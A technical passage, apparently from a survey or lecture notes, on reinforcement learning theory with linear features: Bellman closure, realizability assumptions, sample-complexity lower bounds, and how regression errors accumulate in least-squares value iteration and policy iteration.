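The last policy treats s₁ and s₂ differently, which no policy that is greedy for a nonzero θ can do. Zanette and colleagues use a similar construction, with two separate chains of states that offer a choice only at the end, to prove that closure doesn't make every policy's Q-function linear. They also prove that closure can fail even when every policy's Q-function is linear.

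Closure does ensure that greedy policies have linear Q-functions, a result that Mhammedi and colleagues credit to Golowich and Moitra. The argument is short when there are finitely many states and no ties between actions. If a policy is greedy for w and ε is small enough, replacing w with w + εv leaves the best actions unchanged, so the expected greedy value changes by ε times the expected value of φ(s′, a′)·v under that policy. Closure makes the old and new expected values linear in the current features, so their difference is linear too. Hence the policy's backup of any linear function is linear, and working backward from the last step gives a linear Q-function. When actions tie, a greedy policy can have a nonlinear Q-function. In the small example, every policy is greedy at θ = 0, including the one with the nonlinear Q-function.

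s₁ and s₂ have the same features and rewards, and merging them would give a linear MDP with one feature, so one might object that they are really the same state. The regulator is a partial answer, since its states all differ, but a small change to the earlier three-state linear MDP gives an answer that needs no restriction on the weights.

In that process, the features have the form (p, 1 − p). The two actions have p = 1 and 0.5 in state A, 0.75 and 0.25 in B, and 0.5 and 0 in C. A linear function is w₂ + p(w₁ − w₂), so the best action in every state is the one with the larger p if w₁ exceeds w₂, and the one with the smaller p otherwise. The larger p in B is halfway between the larger p in A and the larger p in C, and the same is true of the smaller p. Every greedy value function therefore gives B the average of its values at A and C.

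Going left in B leads to A, B and C with probabilities 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. Suppose we move 0.1 from B to A and another 0.1 from B to C, so the probabilities become 0.70, 0.05 and 0.25. The expected value of every greedy value function stays the same, so the Bellman operator still maps linear functions to linear functions. But the transitions are no longer linear. The feature vector for going left in B is halfway between those of A's two actions, which lead to A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4, so linearity would require going left in B to lead to A with probability 0.6, not 0.7.

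The change does affect the backups of other value functions. For the next-state values 0, 10 and 5, the backup for going left in B was 4, which fitted the weights (3, 7). It is now 0.75 + 0.5 + 1.25 = 2.5, while the other five backups still fit only those weights, so no weights fit all six. LSVI with these features never produces next-state values like these.

Closure can require far fewer features than linear transitions. To prove that closure is more general, Zanette and colleagues use a chain in which the agent starts in the middle and can move left, move right or stay. Only the two ends have rewards, and the agent must move in the same direction at every step to collect one. The first feature marks moving right after always moving right, and the second does the same for the left. If the next-step weights are (θ₁, θ₂), the backup has weights max(0, θ₁) and max(0, θ₂), because leaving either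 path earns nothing. Two features are therefore enough at the reachable states for a chain of any length. Linear transitions would require at least 2h + 1 features at step h, one for each position the agent might reach next.

### A disputed equivalence

Yang and Wang claim the opposite in their Proposition 2, where they state that if the rewards are linear, zero Bellman error is equivalent to linear transitions. It is undisputed that linear transitions give zero Bellman error, but the counterexamples show that zero Bellman error does not imply linear transitions.

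Yang and Wang study discounted problems with the same features at all times, whereas Zanette and colleagues let the features change from step to step. This difference doesn't explain the conflict, because the two-step example also works in the discounted setting. Both first actions have features (1, 0), the second-step actions have features (0, 1) and (0, −1), and an added final state, where the process stays without reward, has features (0, 0). The backup of the weights (u, θ) then has weights (γ|θ|, 1/2). Closure holds, even though the two first actions have the same features and lead to different states.

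The gap is in the last step of Yang and Wang's proof. They take as many linearly independent greedy value functions as possible and make them the columns of a matrix A with one row per state. If P is the matrix of transition probabilities, closure implies that every column of PA is linear in the features. To recover P, they multiply PA by Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹. This requires AAᵀ to be invertible, which is true only if the greedy value functions span all functions of the state.

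In the two-step example, every greedy value function takes equal values at s₁ and s₂. Restricted to those states, A is a single column of ones, so AAᵀ is a two-by-two matrix of ones, which has no inverse. In the modified three-state example, the greedy value functions span only two of the three dimensions, because the value at B is always the average of the values at the other two states. Closure does not constrain changes in the transition probabilities that leave the expected value of every greedy value function unchanged.

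The number of independent greedy value functions can exceed the number of features, contrary to a claim in the proof, because taking a maximum can create new independent functions. Suppose one state has two actions with features +1 and −1, and another has a single action with feature 1. The weights 1 and −1 then produce the greedy values (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are independent even though there is only one feature. If the claim were true, AAᵀ could be invertible only with at least as many features as states, which would make the proposition almost useless.

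Closure does imply linear transitions if the greedy value functions span all functions of the next state, so a corrected version of the proposition covers some useful cases. Under this condition, the function that equals 1 at a given state and 0 elsewhere is a linear combination of greedy value functions. Its expected value is the probability of reaching that state, and this probability is linear because the expected value of each greedy value function is linear.

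Yang and Wang thank Zhuoran Yang, a co-author of Jin and colleagues' paper, for finding a flaw in their initial proof, so the published proof is a corrected version. Zanette and colleagues cite the proposition only for the direction that holds and don't discuss the other. Later papers by Golowich and Moitra and by Mhammedi and colleagues side with them, describing closure as a strict generalisation of linear MDPs.

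### Closure for every policy

Jin and colleagues recover linear transitions from a stronger form of closure. Their Proposition 5.1 replaces the Bellman operator with the operator of a fixed policy π, which uses the value of the action that π chooses instead of the best one:

(Tₕ^π f)(s, a) = rₕ(s, a) + E[ f(s′, π(s′)) ].

By the proposition, the transition probabilities must be linear in the features if there are finitely many states, every state has at least two actions with different features, and the operator Tₕ^π maps linear functions to linear functions for every policy π.

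The proof covers one next state at a time. Let x be a state with two actions whose features differ. Some linear function f gives the first action a value exactly 1 higher than the second. Let two policies agree everywhere except at x, where one chooses the first action and the other chooses the second. The value of f at the next state differs between the policies only if that state is x, and then by 1, so their backups at each (s, a) differ by the probability of moving to x. Both backups are linear by assumption, so this probability is a difference of two linear functions and is also linear. Repeating the argument for every state shows that the transitions are linear.

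In the two-step example, take x = s₁ and let f be half the feature. Choosing +1 in both states gives the backups 1/2 and 1/2. Switching to −1 in s₁ changes them to −1/2 and 1/2. The difference is (1, 0), whose entries are the probabilities of reaching s₁ under each first action. The second pair of backups isn't linear, so this process violates the stronger condition even though it satisfies ordinary closure. The proof relies on changing the action in one state while keeping f and the other actions fixed. This isn't possible with the Bellman operator, because f determines the action in every state.

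The condition on actions also matters. Suppose two states each have a single action with feature 1, and the process alternates between them. If the rewards are constant, the Bellman operator for the only policy maps constant functions to constant functions. The transitions still aren't linear, because the two states have the same feature but different successors, and there is no other policy that could separate them.

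### Adding a feature can destroy closure

In linear regression, an extra feature never makes the best possible fit worse, because the regression can give it a weight of zero. Likewise, if the transitions or Q* are linear in the features, they stay linear when we add another. But an extra feature can help or hurt closure, because it provides more functions to represent the backups and also adds functions whose backups must be linear.

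Kakade and Sun show this by adding the cube of the first state variable to their ten features, which breaks closure. The same happens in the one-dimensional regulator if we add s³. A function with weight c on s³ has a greedy value containing cs³, and its expected next-step value contains

c(s + a)³ + 3cσ²(s + a).

This expression includes the terms s²a, sa², a³, s and a, none of which is among the five features. Adding the missing terms doesn't solve the problem. Once s²a is a feature, the function −a² + s²a is linear in the features, and its maximum over actions is s⁴/4. Its backup therefore requires fourth powers, and adding those creates a need for still higher powers.

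The cube has zero weight in Q* and in every iterate of exact value iteration starting from zero. But a regression on noisy samples will usually give it a small nonzero weight, and the target for the next regression is then no longer linear.

Adding an informative feature can break closure. In the two-step example, suppose we add a second-step feature that equals 1 in s₁ and 0 in s₂, with weight u. The greedy values become |θ| + u in s₁ and |θ| in s₂. The two first-step actions have identical features, so no linear function can match these values unless u is zero. Closure holds again if the first-step features also distinguish the two actions. A separate indicator for every state-action pair always gives closure, so adding features one at a time can destroy closure and later restore it.

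This is consistent with Boyan and Moore's gridworld results, where switching from linear to quadratic regression made value iteration diverge because the extra functions let errors grow in more ways.

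## Realizability: assuming only that the value functions are linear

Closure is fragile because it constrains even functions that no one needs to represent, such as the cubic ones for which it failed in the regulator. Realizability avoids this problem by requiring only that certain value functions be linear, with no condition on the backups of any others.

The weaker version assumes only that Q* is linear, so each step h has a weight vector θₕ* with Qₕ*(s, a) = φ(s, a)·θₕ* at every state-action pair. The stronger version assumes that the Q-function of every policy is linear, with weights that depend on the policy. It implies the weaker version because it covers the optimal policy. The two versions are the same if an episode has only one step, because every Q-function is then the reward.

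Adding features therefore never breaks realizability. In *Frozen Policy Iteration*, Ke, Zhang and Wang (2026) consider this important in practice because modern systems use very large neural networks, and selecting features that preserve closure could be intractable. Adding features also preserves linear transitions, but realizability can hold with far fewer features. For example, if every reward is zero, one feature is enough for any number of states, even when transitions are deterministic.

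### Neither version gives closure

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example satisfies both versions of realizability, since its only Q-function is zero, yet LSVI can diverge on it.

Closure can also fail when the rewards are not zero. In a version of an example by Ke and colleagues, a starting state has two actions with the same feature vector and zero reward. They lead to two separate states, each with its own feature and a single action with reward 1. Both first actions have value 1, so every policy has the same Q-function, and it is linear. But a linear function can assign values 3 and 5 to the two later states. Its backup then assigns 3 to one first action and 5 to the other, which no linear function can match because the two actions have the same features.

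LSVI is therefore unreliable under either version, but another algorithm might succeed. That depends partly on how the learner gets its data:

- With known transitions, the learner knows every transition probability and lacks only the rewards.
- With a generative model, it can request a sample from any state-action pair.
- With local access, it can restart a simulator, but only from states it has already visited.
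- Online, it can only play episodes from the start and observe what happens.

An impossibility result for one kind of access also applies to those further down the list, and an algorithm for one kind also works for those further up.

### When only Q* is linear

If Q* is linear, d numbers per step are enough to describe an optimal policy. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) listed as an open problem whether a planner with a simulator can find these numbers quickly. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) proved that no planner can do so in general.

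Their planner has a generative model, knows the features, and has a guarantee that Q* is exactly linear and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Given a state, it makes some queries and returns an action. Suppose that acting on its answers always gives a policy whose value is within 9/128 of the best possible from every state. Then, in the worst case, the expected number of queries is at least

min( e^Ω(d), Ω(2^H) ),

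where Ω(x) means at least a constant times x. The cost is exponential in the number of features or in the number of steps, whichever gives the smaller number. For discounted problems with a discount factor of at least 2/3, the bound is e^Ω(d).

The proof hides one good action among a huge number of bad ones. Each action a has its own unit vector v(a) in d − 1 dimensions, and the vectors are nearly orthogonal. If we let the inner product of two different vectors be at most 1/5 in size, a standard geometric result, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, provides about e^((d−1)/200) of them. One action, a*, is secretly the best everywhere. The process then works as follows:

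1. Taking a* earns a reward and ends the game, so no further reward is available.
2. Repeating an earlier action ends the game with no reward.
3. Any other action earns nothing before the last step and leads one level down a tree, where each state records the actions taken so far.
4. At the last step, a new wrong action pays 1 with a probability of at most ε = 1/(3 × 2^H), and otherwise pays nothing.

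Weisz and colleagues choose the features and the reward for a* so that, as long as the game is not over and a is not a repeat,

Qₕ*(s, a) = ε [ cₕ + 2^(H−h+1) σ(s, a) v(a)·v(a*) ].

This is linear in the features (cₕ, 2^(H−h+1) σ(s, a) v(a)), with weights ε(1, v(a*)), and only the weights depend on the secret action a*. The constants cₕ and the scales σ(s, a), which lie between 1/5 and 1, are chosen so that a wrong action is worth exactly as much as taking a* one step later. After action a, the scale of each possible next action a′ is 0.6 + 2σ(s, a) v(a)·v(a′). Using the same formula for every a′ keeps the scales from revealing a*.

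The factor 2^(H−h+1) doubles with each step back from the end. At the start of a long episode, a* has value about 0.53 and every other action has value between 0.13 and 0.27, so choosing a wrong action loses at least about 0.26. At the last step, the wrong actions all have values between 0 and ε. Until a planner tries a*, every reward it receives is zero, apart from very rare rewards at the last step. It must either try a large share of the actions or make roughly 1/ε queries to detect the rare rewards.

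With 20 steps and 4,001 features, there are about 485 million actions, and ε is about one in three million. The constants in the proof give a lower bound of about 250,000 expected queries. Each further step doubles this bound until the number of actions limits it. Weisz and colleagues allow inner products of up to 1/4, which strictly gives growth by a factor of only 1.5 per step. Lowering the limit to 1/5 gives the 2^H they state.

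LSVI comes fairly close to this bound. Weisz and colleagues prove that it finds a good policy under linear Q* if it makes roughly (2d)^(H+1) queries, up to factors polynomial in H and the accuracy. The target of each regression differs from Q* by the previous regression's error, and fitting it can multiply that error by about 2 + √(2d). With 50 features the factor is 12, so the bound on the error grows about 60-billion-fold over ten steps.

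The construction depends on random rewards at the last step. Its transitions and other rewards are deterministic, and if the last-step rewards were too, a learner could find the optimal policy after at most d mistakes, by a 2013 result of Wen and Van Roy. The construction also depends on the tiny differences in value near the end. Du and colleagues show that a generative model is enough if the best action in every state beats the others by a fixed margin. Once the estimates are accurate to within half the margin, the greedy action is exactly optimal, so a planner can run the greedy policy to get unbiased estimates for the step before.

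The construction also needs exponentially many actions, and Weisz and colleagues left open what happens with a constant number. But the large action set can't be the only reason planning is hard, because the stronger version of realizability allows efficient planning with any number of actions.

### Features that are slightly wrong

Real features rarely represent value functions exactly. Du and colleagues studied the case where every policy's Q-function is within δ of a linear function. They proved that finding a policy within 1/2 of optimal, with probability 0.9, can take a number of episodes of order

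min( S, 2^H, exp(dδ²/16) ),

where S is the number of states. The number is therefore exponential in H once δ exceeds a constant times √(H/d). This holds with two actions, deterministic rewards and known, deterministic transitions, so the difficulty is not one of exploring an unknown environment.

Their example is a binary tree in which one state at the bottom has reward 1 and every other state has reward 0. The learner can find that state only by searching. With 20 levels, the bottom has 524,288 states. About 10,500 dimensions are enough to give each of them a unit vector, with all pairwise inner products at most 0.1 in absolute value. If the weights are the rewarded state's own vector, the prediction is 1 at that state and at most 0.1 in absolute value at the others, so δ is 0.1. The same method works at every other level. Even with this small error, the learner can't find the right weights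 without first finding the reward.

Du and colleagues prove the same bound for processes in which each transition probability is within δ of a linear function. This doesn't contradict the results for approximate linear MDPs, because those limit the total variation distance. With half a million possible next states, an error of 0.1 in each probability allows almost any distribution.

In a reply, Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, observed that all these results rest on a one-step problem with a slightly wrong linear model. They argued that learning is efficient if the linear fit is accurate enough. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, located the threshold from both sides. Suppose the rewards of the actions are within ε of a linear function, and we want an action within δ of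 the best:

- If δ is more than 2ε(1 + √(2d)), about 4d log log d + 16 well-chosen queries are enough, however many actions there are.
- For smaller δ, some feature maps require at least ½ exp((d − 1)ε²/(8δ²)) queries.

With 50 features accurate to ε = 0.01, about 290 queries find an action within roughly 0.22 of the best. Bringing that gap much closer to ε can take exponentially many queries. For a fixed target gap δ, the features must therefore be accurate to about 1/√d. Ordinary regression doesn't amplify the error this way, because it measures average error on the distribution that supplied the data. A planner, however, picks the action with the highest predicted value, which may be where the fit is worst.

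### Policy iteration when every Q-function is linear

Under the stronger version of realizability, a planner can replace value iteration with policy iteration, which estimates the Q-function of the current policy and then switches to the policy that is greedy for that estimate. Lattimore and colleagues analysed the following method for discounted problems with a generative model:

1. Choose a core set of at most 4d log log d + 16 state-action pairs whose features represent all the others well.
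2. From each pair in the core set, simulate the current policy many times and average the discounted rewards.
3. Fit weights to these averages by weighted least squares, which gives an estimate at every state-action pair.
4. Make the greedy policy for this estimate the new current policy, and return to the second step.

The regression in the third step always has a nearly linear target, because the target is the Q-function of a policy. A bad estimate may lead to a worse policy, but that policy also has a linear Q-function, so the next target is nearly linear too. In value iteration, a bad estimate becomes part of the next target, which then need not be close to the Q-function of any policy.

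If every policy's Q-function is within ε of a linear function, the final policy's value is within a constant times ε√d/(1 − γ)² of optimal. The method needs about d/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴) samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, and this number does not depend on the number of states or actions. When the Q-functions are exactly linear, ε is only the error in the simulated averages, which more samples can make arbitrarily small. The results of Du and colleagues imply that no efficient method can avoid the factor √d in general.

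With the core set, each regression multiplies errors by at most about √(2d). Value iteration can use the same core set, but it multiplies errors by this factor again at every step, as in the bound for linear Q*. In policy iteration, the factor applies once to the error in evaluating each policy, and discounting keeps the sum of these errors finite.

Policy iteration also solves the two-state example immediately. There is only one policy and every simulation returns zero, so the first fit gives the correct weight of zero. If the rewards are noisy, the simulated totals still average close to zero, and the small error never enters a later target.

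### Learning without a simulator

Policy iteration needs to examine every feature vector to choose the core set, and then to restart from that set. According to Ke and colleagues, algorithms from 2022 need only local access. It was an open question whether an online learner could manage with polynomially many samples until *Online RL in Linearly q^π-Realizable MDPs* (Weisz, György and Szepesvári, 2023) gave an algorithm that does.

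They began by asking why a process with linear Q-functions can fail to be a linear MDP. The range of a state is the largest difference between the Q-values of any two actions there, over all policies. If no state has a range close to zero, the transitions and rewards must be approximately linear.

The following argument is similar to Jin and colleagues' proof that closure for every policy implies linear transitions, but simpler. If two policies differ only in state x, their Q-functions at an earlier state-action pair differ by the probability of reaching x times the difference in value between the two actions chosen at x. Both Q-functions are linear, so dividing by that difference in value gives a linear formula for the probability. If the two actions have the same value, the division is impossible, and the probability of reaching x can depend on the earlier state and action in any way.

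States with a range near zero are also the states where the choice of action hardly matters. Weisz and colleagues therefore skip them by following a fixed policy until the process reaches a state with a larger range, adding the rewards along the way into one. The resulting problem is approximately a linear MDP. In the example with two later states that each give a reward of 1, skipping those states leaves one decision between two actions that both give a reward of 1, and a single feature represents this exactly.

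The learner doesn't know the ranges in advance, so the algorithm, SkippyEleanor, guesses which states to skip, then runs a version of Eleanor, an optimistic exploration method by Zanette and colleagues, on the shortened process. If the new data contradict the guess, it uses the contradiction to improve its estimate of the ranges. It makes at most about d such corrections at each step, up to logarithmic factors. With high probability, it finds a policy within ε of optimal after about H¹¹d⁷/ε² interactions, if any error in the linear fit is small enough.

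This bound is polynomial but far from practical. With ten steps and ten features, it is already 10¹⁸/ε². The algorithm also has to solve an optimisation problem at each stage, and Weisz and colleagues know no efficient way to do this. Ke and colleagues mention a 2025 algorithm by Mhammedi that uses a classification subroutine instead, but that subroutine can be NP-hard in the worst case.

### Frozen Policy Iteration

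Ke and colleagues developed an online algorithm that is efficient in both samples and computation when transitions are deterministic, even if starting states and rewards are random. This setting includes standard control benchmarks such as CartPole, where the randomness comes mainly from the starting position.

Running policy iteration online is difficult because the policy keeps changing. A total reward recorded last week describes last week's policy. With a simulator, the learner can return to the same state and run the new policy, but if starting states are random, it may never see that state again. Frozen Policy Iteration makes sure that old records stay valid:

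1. Call a state-action pair covered if the recorded data determine its value to within a chosen accuracy, judging by its features.
2. In a state where every action is covered, take the greedy action. Otherwise, take an uncovered action.
3. After the episode, find the last step at which the action was uncovered. Record only that state-action pair, with the total reward from there to the end.
4. Once every action in a state is covered, freeze the estimates there, so that later data never change the action.

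After the recorded step, the episode passes only through states where every action is covered, so the policy there no longer changes. Because the transitions are deterministic, repeating the recorded action from the same state would lead through the same states. The recorded total is therefore an unbiased sample of the Q-function of the current policy and every later one, and the learner never needs to collect it again.

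If the Q-functions are exactly linear, the regret over T episodes is at most about √(d²H⁶T), ignoring logarithmic factors. This is the best possible rate for one-step problems. An error of κ in the linear fit adds about √d H²Tκ to the regret. The running time is polynomial in d, H and T, and proportional to the number of actions.

Ke and colleagues also tried a simpler version of their algorithm on CartPole and an inverted pendulum, using features that divide each dimension of the state into four tiles. Averaged over five runs, this version did better than the same algorithm without freezing. Freezing can therefore help in practice, although such coarse features are not guaranteed to make every Q-function linear.

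The method doesn't extend directly to random transitions, because one episode then samples only one of many possible continuations. Another continuation could pass through uncovered states, where the policy will later change and make the recorded total out of date. Ke and colleagues leave this case open.

### When only some policies have linear Q-functions

The assumption that every policy's Q-function is linear covers many policies that no sensible learner would use. Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, studied a compromise that assumes linear Q-functions only for the policies in a given class. The learner has a generative model and must find a policy nearly as good as the best one in the class.

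Their first class contains the greedy policies for a second feature map φ′, meaning those that take the action with the largest φ′(s, a)·w for some w. Getting within 0.05 of the best policy in this class is NP-hard, even with two actions. The proof converts logical formulas into decision processes so that a nearly optimal policy would reveal how many of a formula's clauses can be true together.

The second class contains softmax policies, which choose actions at random but favour those with larger φ′(s, a)·w. For this class, Karimi and Tan assume that even randomised algorithms need exponential time to solve such logical problems, which implies that the running time must grow roughly exponentially in the cube root of d. Both results concern computation, so they leave open whether a learner with unlimited computing time could learn from few samples.

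The hardness depends on φ′ differing from φ. After its first policy, Lattimore and colleagues' method evaluates only policies that are greedy for φ. If those are the policies with linear Q-functions and the method starts from one of them, every regression has a linear target and the error bound still holds. When φ′ is different, the first greedy step can produce a policy outside the class, whose Q-function need not be linear.

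The linear quadratic regulator is a natural example where the two maps agree. If the weight on the squared action is negative, a policy that is greedy with respect to a linear combination of its quadratic features takes an action proportional to the state, and every policy of this form has a quadratic Q-function. Most other policies don't have quadratic Q-functions, so the regulator violates the stronger version of realizability, but policy iteration never needs to evaluate those policies.

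## How regression errors add up when the data are given

Value iteration can fail even when every policy's Q-function is linear, because its targets come from its own inexact estimates. We can isolate the effect of closure by setting exploration aside and assuming that the learner either can sample any state-action pair or already has a fixed dataset. The analysis then depends on how the errors of H successive regressions combine.

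### Choosing where to sample

With a generative model, we can choose the state-action pairs for each regression in LSVI. In the earlier three-state process, the features have the form (p, 1 − p). Suppose half of n samples have p = 0.5, the other half have p = 0.75, and we want a prediction at p = 0. Since (0, 1) = 3 × (0.5, 0.5) − 2 × (0.75, 0.25), the regression predicts three times the first group's average minus twice the second's. If each target has noise with variance σ², the prediction has variance 26σ²/n. Taking half the samples at p = 0 and half at p = 1 reduces this to 2σ²/n.

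Let ρ be the share of samples at each state-action pair, and let Λ be the average of the d × d matrix φφᵀ under ρ. The prediction at a feature vector φ then has variance (σ²/n) φᵀΛ⁻¹φ. A G-optimal design is a choice of ρ that minimizes the largest value of φᵀΛ⁻¹φ. By a 1960 theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz, which *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (2021) uses in this form, this minimum is at most d, however many state-action pairs there are. No design can get below d, because the average of φᵀΛ⁻¹φ over the samples is always d.

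Kakade and Sun find such a design by maximising the determinant of Λ, and it needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different state-action pairs. In the three-state process, the design consists of the two end points, p = 0 and p = 1.

A good design is enough to stop the divergence in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example. The best design takes every sample from the second state, where the feature is larger. Each sweep then multiplies the weight by γ instead of 6γ/5, so the weight shrinks. With more features, a good design no longer guarantees that the weights shrink.

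### The error of one regression

Under closure, the average target at step h is φ(s, a)·w for some weight vector w, which the regression estimates from noisy targets. Jamieson bounds the error in two steps, assuming the noise is at most H in size.

The first step bounds the error in the weights, ŵ − w. Measured by √((ŵ − w)ᵀ nΛ (ŵ − w)), which gives more weight to directions with more data, the error is at most about H√d. Each of d perpendicular directions contributes an error of order H, and their squares add. The second step applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the prediction error at φ is at most this quantity times √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ/n). The design limits the latter factor to √(d/n), so the error at every state-action pair is at most about

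√(d/n) × H√d = Hd/√n,

ignoring constants and logarithms. For one feature vector fixed in advance, the typical error would be only H√(d/n). The extra √d is the price of a bound that covers all state-action pairs at once, which LSVI needs because it maximises over actions.

The argument also requires fresh samples at every step. If LSVI reused the samples that produced wₕ₊₁, the noise in the new targets would no longer be independent of the function being backed up.

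### From H regressions to one policy

Let Δₕ = Q̂ₕ − TₕQ̂ₕ₊₁ be the error of the regression at step h, and let ζₕ be its largest absolute value. Jamieson compares the value of the greedy policy π̂ with the optimal value by placing LSVI's own estimate V̂, the largest Q̂ value in the starting state, between them:

V* − V^π̂ = (V* − V̂) + (V̂ − V^π̂).

For the first difference, follow the optimal policy. V̂ is at least the estimated value of the optimal action, since it is a maximum over all actions. Replacing that estimate with the backup plus Δ₁ cancels the reward and leaves −Δ₁ plus the same difference one step later. Repeating this to the end of the episode shows that V* − V̂ is at most the expected sum of −Δₕ along the optimal policy's path. The same calculation along the greedy policy's path shows that V̂ − V^π̂ equals the expected sum of Δₕ there. Each sum is at most ζ₁ + … + ζ_H, so

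V* − V^π̂ ≤ 2(ζ₁ + … + ζ_H).

The errors add because the exact backup never enlarges them and each regression contributes only its own noise. Substituting Hd/√n for each ζₕ gives a loss of at most about H²d/√n. LSVI therefore needs about d²H⁴/ε² samples per step, or d²H⁵/ε² in total, to get within ε of optimal, regardless of the number of states and actions. With four features, ten steps and a million samples per step, each regression is off by about 0.04, and the policy loses at most about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 10, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

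Kakade and Sun first bound the distance between Q̂ₕ and Qₕ*, then add up the loss that this distance can cause the greedy policy at every step, which gives a bound of H³d/√n. The extra factor of H comes from their slightly less direct proof, not from the algorithm.

### When only Q* is linear

Each regression's targets contain error from the next step's estimate. Without closure, this error can have any shape, and the regression fits a linear function to it too. Suppose the error is at most e in absolute value.

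The fitted value at φ is a weighted sum of the targets, where the target for the pair with features φᵢ has coefficient ρᵢ φᵀΛ⁻¹φᵢ. Some coefficients may be negative, so errors of opposite sign can reinforce each other. In the worst case, the regression multiplies e by the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. By Cauchy–Schwarz, this sum is at most √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), which is at most √d for a G-optimal design. The √(2d) in the bound of Weisz and colleagues comes from using a nearly optimal design with fewer points.

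If each regression adds a fresh error of ζ, the two recursions are

- with closure, eₕ ≤ eₕ₊₁ + ζ;
- with only Q* linear, eₕ ≤ √d eₕ₊₁ + ζ.

With four features, √d is 2, and the bounds on the first-step error are:

| Steps | With closure | With only Q* linear |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5ζ | 31ζ |
| 10 | 10ζ | 1,023ζ |
| 20 | 20ζ | 1,048,575ζ |

Over ten steps, the bound is about 100 times larger without closure. Since the error of a regression falls with the square root of the sample size, reaching the same bound without closure takes about 10,000 times as many samples.

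### Limiting extrapolation

The sum of absolute coefficients also explains why the anchor-point method of Zanette and colleagues is more stable. It picks the coefficients on the anchors to make this sum as small as possible. Let C be the largest such sum at any state-action pair. If Q* is within a distance α of a linear function, the error at one step is at most

(1 + C)α + (sampling error) + C × (error at the next step).

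With anchors at p = 0 and p = 1 in the three-state process, the coefficients are 1 − p and p, so C = 1 and errors add. With anchors at p = 0.5 and p = 0.75, the coefficients for predicting at p = 0 are 3 and −2, so C = 5. Over ten steps, errors could grow by a factor of 5¹⁰, or almost ten million.

If C is at most 1 + 1/H, then C^H is below e ≈ 2.72 for any horizon H. With K anchors per step, the method then needs about KH⁵/ε² samples and multiplies the approximation error α by at most a constant times H². This guarantee does not require closure, and holds even if the inherent Bellman error is infinite.

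It is difficult to keep both C and K small. Averaging methods always have C = 1 but may need exponentially many anchors. A G-optimal design needs few points but only limits the corresponding factor to √d. Zanette and colleagues found small values of C with modest sets of anchors in their simulations, so both can be small on particular problems, but a small feature dimension doesn't guarantee this.

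### A small inherent Bellman error

Suppose closure nearly holds, with inherent Bellman error ε. Each backup is then within ε of some linear function, as long as the fitted weights stay in the bounded set that the definition covers. The regression recovers that linear function but also fits the leftover differences. They are at most ε at the sampled pairs, so their fitted values are at most √d ε elsewhere. The total regression error is therefore

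ζₕ ≤ (sampling error) + (1 + √d)ε.

Imperfect closure adds to each regression's error but doesn't multiply the next one's. It adds at most 2H(1 + √d)ε to the greedy policy's loss, which is 0.6 when d = 4, H = 10 and ε = 0.01.

The factor √d appears here too, but only once per step. When only Q* is linear, a backup's distance from the linear functions can be as large as the previous error, so the factor compounds. A small inherent Bellman error keeps this distance below a fixed limit, whatever the previous regression produced.

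In *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Golowich and Moitra (2024) credit Munos and Szepesvári with this kind of guarantee for data that cover the whole state space. Golowich and Moitra say that, in general, no bound can improve on a loss that grows linearly with ε.

### What a fixed dataset must cover

In offline learning, the dataset is fixed. Closure still makes every regression target linear, but the data may not determine the weights. The three-state process, for example, is a linear MDP, so closure holds exactly. Suppose every sample has p = 0.5. The average reward in the data is then 0.5, which fits a reward of p and a reward of 1 − p equally well. The best final action has the largest p in the first case and the smallest p in the second, so the learner can't identify it from any number of these samples.

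Coverage describes how well the data represent the feature directions on which the learner needs predictions. Jamieson measures it by the largest average of φᵀΛ⁻¹φ that any policy can produce at any step, where Λ now comes from the dataset. Calling this number C_all, he shows that offline LSVI under closure loses at most about

√(dH⁴C_all/n).

If the data follow a G-optimal design, C_all is at most d, and the bound becomes the earlier one, H²d/√n. With data at p = 0.5 and p = 0.75, C_all can be as large as 26, compared with 2 for the best design, so the same guarantee requires 13 times as much data. If all the data are at p = 0.5, C_all is infinite.

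The loss bound shows why LSVI needs coverage of every policy. The loss depends on underestimates along the optimal policy's path and overestimates along the greedy policy's path. The greedy policy can't be known in advance because it depends on the errors, and it tends to choose poorly covered actions whose values LSVI has overestimated.

### Covering every feature is not enough

If every policy's Q-function is linear and the data cover every feature direction, one might hope to do without closure. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved that this fails even for estimating the value of a single given policy. They allow the learner the following:

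- The Q-function of every policy is exactly linear in known features of length at most 1.
- At every step, the smallest eigenvalue of Λ is 1/d, which is the largest value possible.
- There are two actions, roughly dH states and deterministic transitions.

Even so, any algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples in the worst case to estimate the policy's value to within a constant error with probability 0.9.

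In their example, each step has m = d/2 ordinary states and one special state. Under the first action, the ordinary states' feature vectors are m perpendicular unit vectors. The special state's feature vector is their sum divided by √m, which also has length 1. Linearity therefore makes the special state worth √m times as much as an ordinary state under the first action. That action leads from every state to the next step's special state, so the factor of √m applies again at every step. The dataset contains all the ordinary states but none of the special ones.

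Ordinary states give no reward until the last step, where the reward is 1 or −1, with mean r₀. This mean is either 0 or m^(−H/2), and the special states' rewards are set to keep every Q-function linear. Starting from the first special state, every policy has value 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The only evidence of which case holds is the slight bias in the last-step rewards, which takes about m^H samples to detect. With eight features and ten steps, the bias is 1 in 1,024, and a learner needs about a million samples. With twenty steps, it needs about a trillion.

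Closure would rule this example out. When r₀ is positive, the ordinary states give no reward before the last step, so a linear reward function would also have to be zero at the special states, but the rewards there are positive.

Wang and colleagues extend the result to finding a good policy by adding an initial choice between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and entering the example's MDP. They also give a version with random transitions and deterministic rewards. A simulator would make both problems easy, because the learner could start from the special state and observe the outcome.

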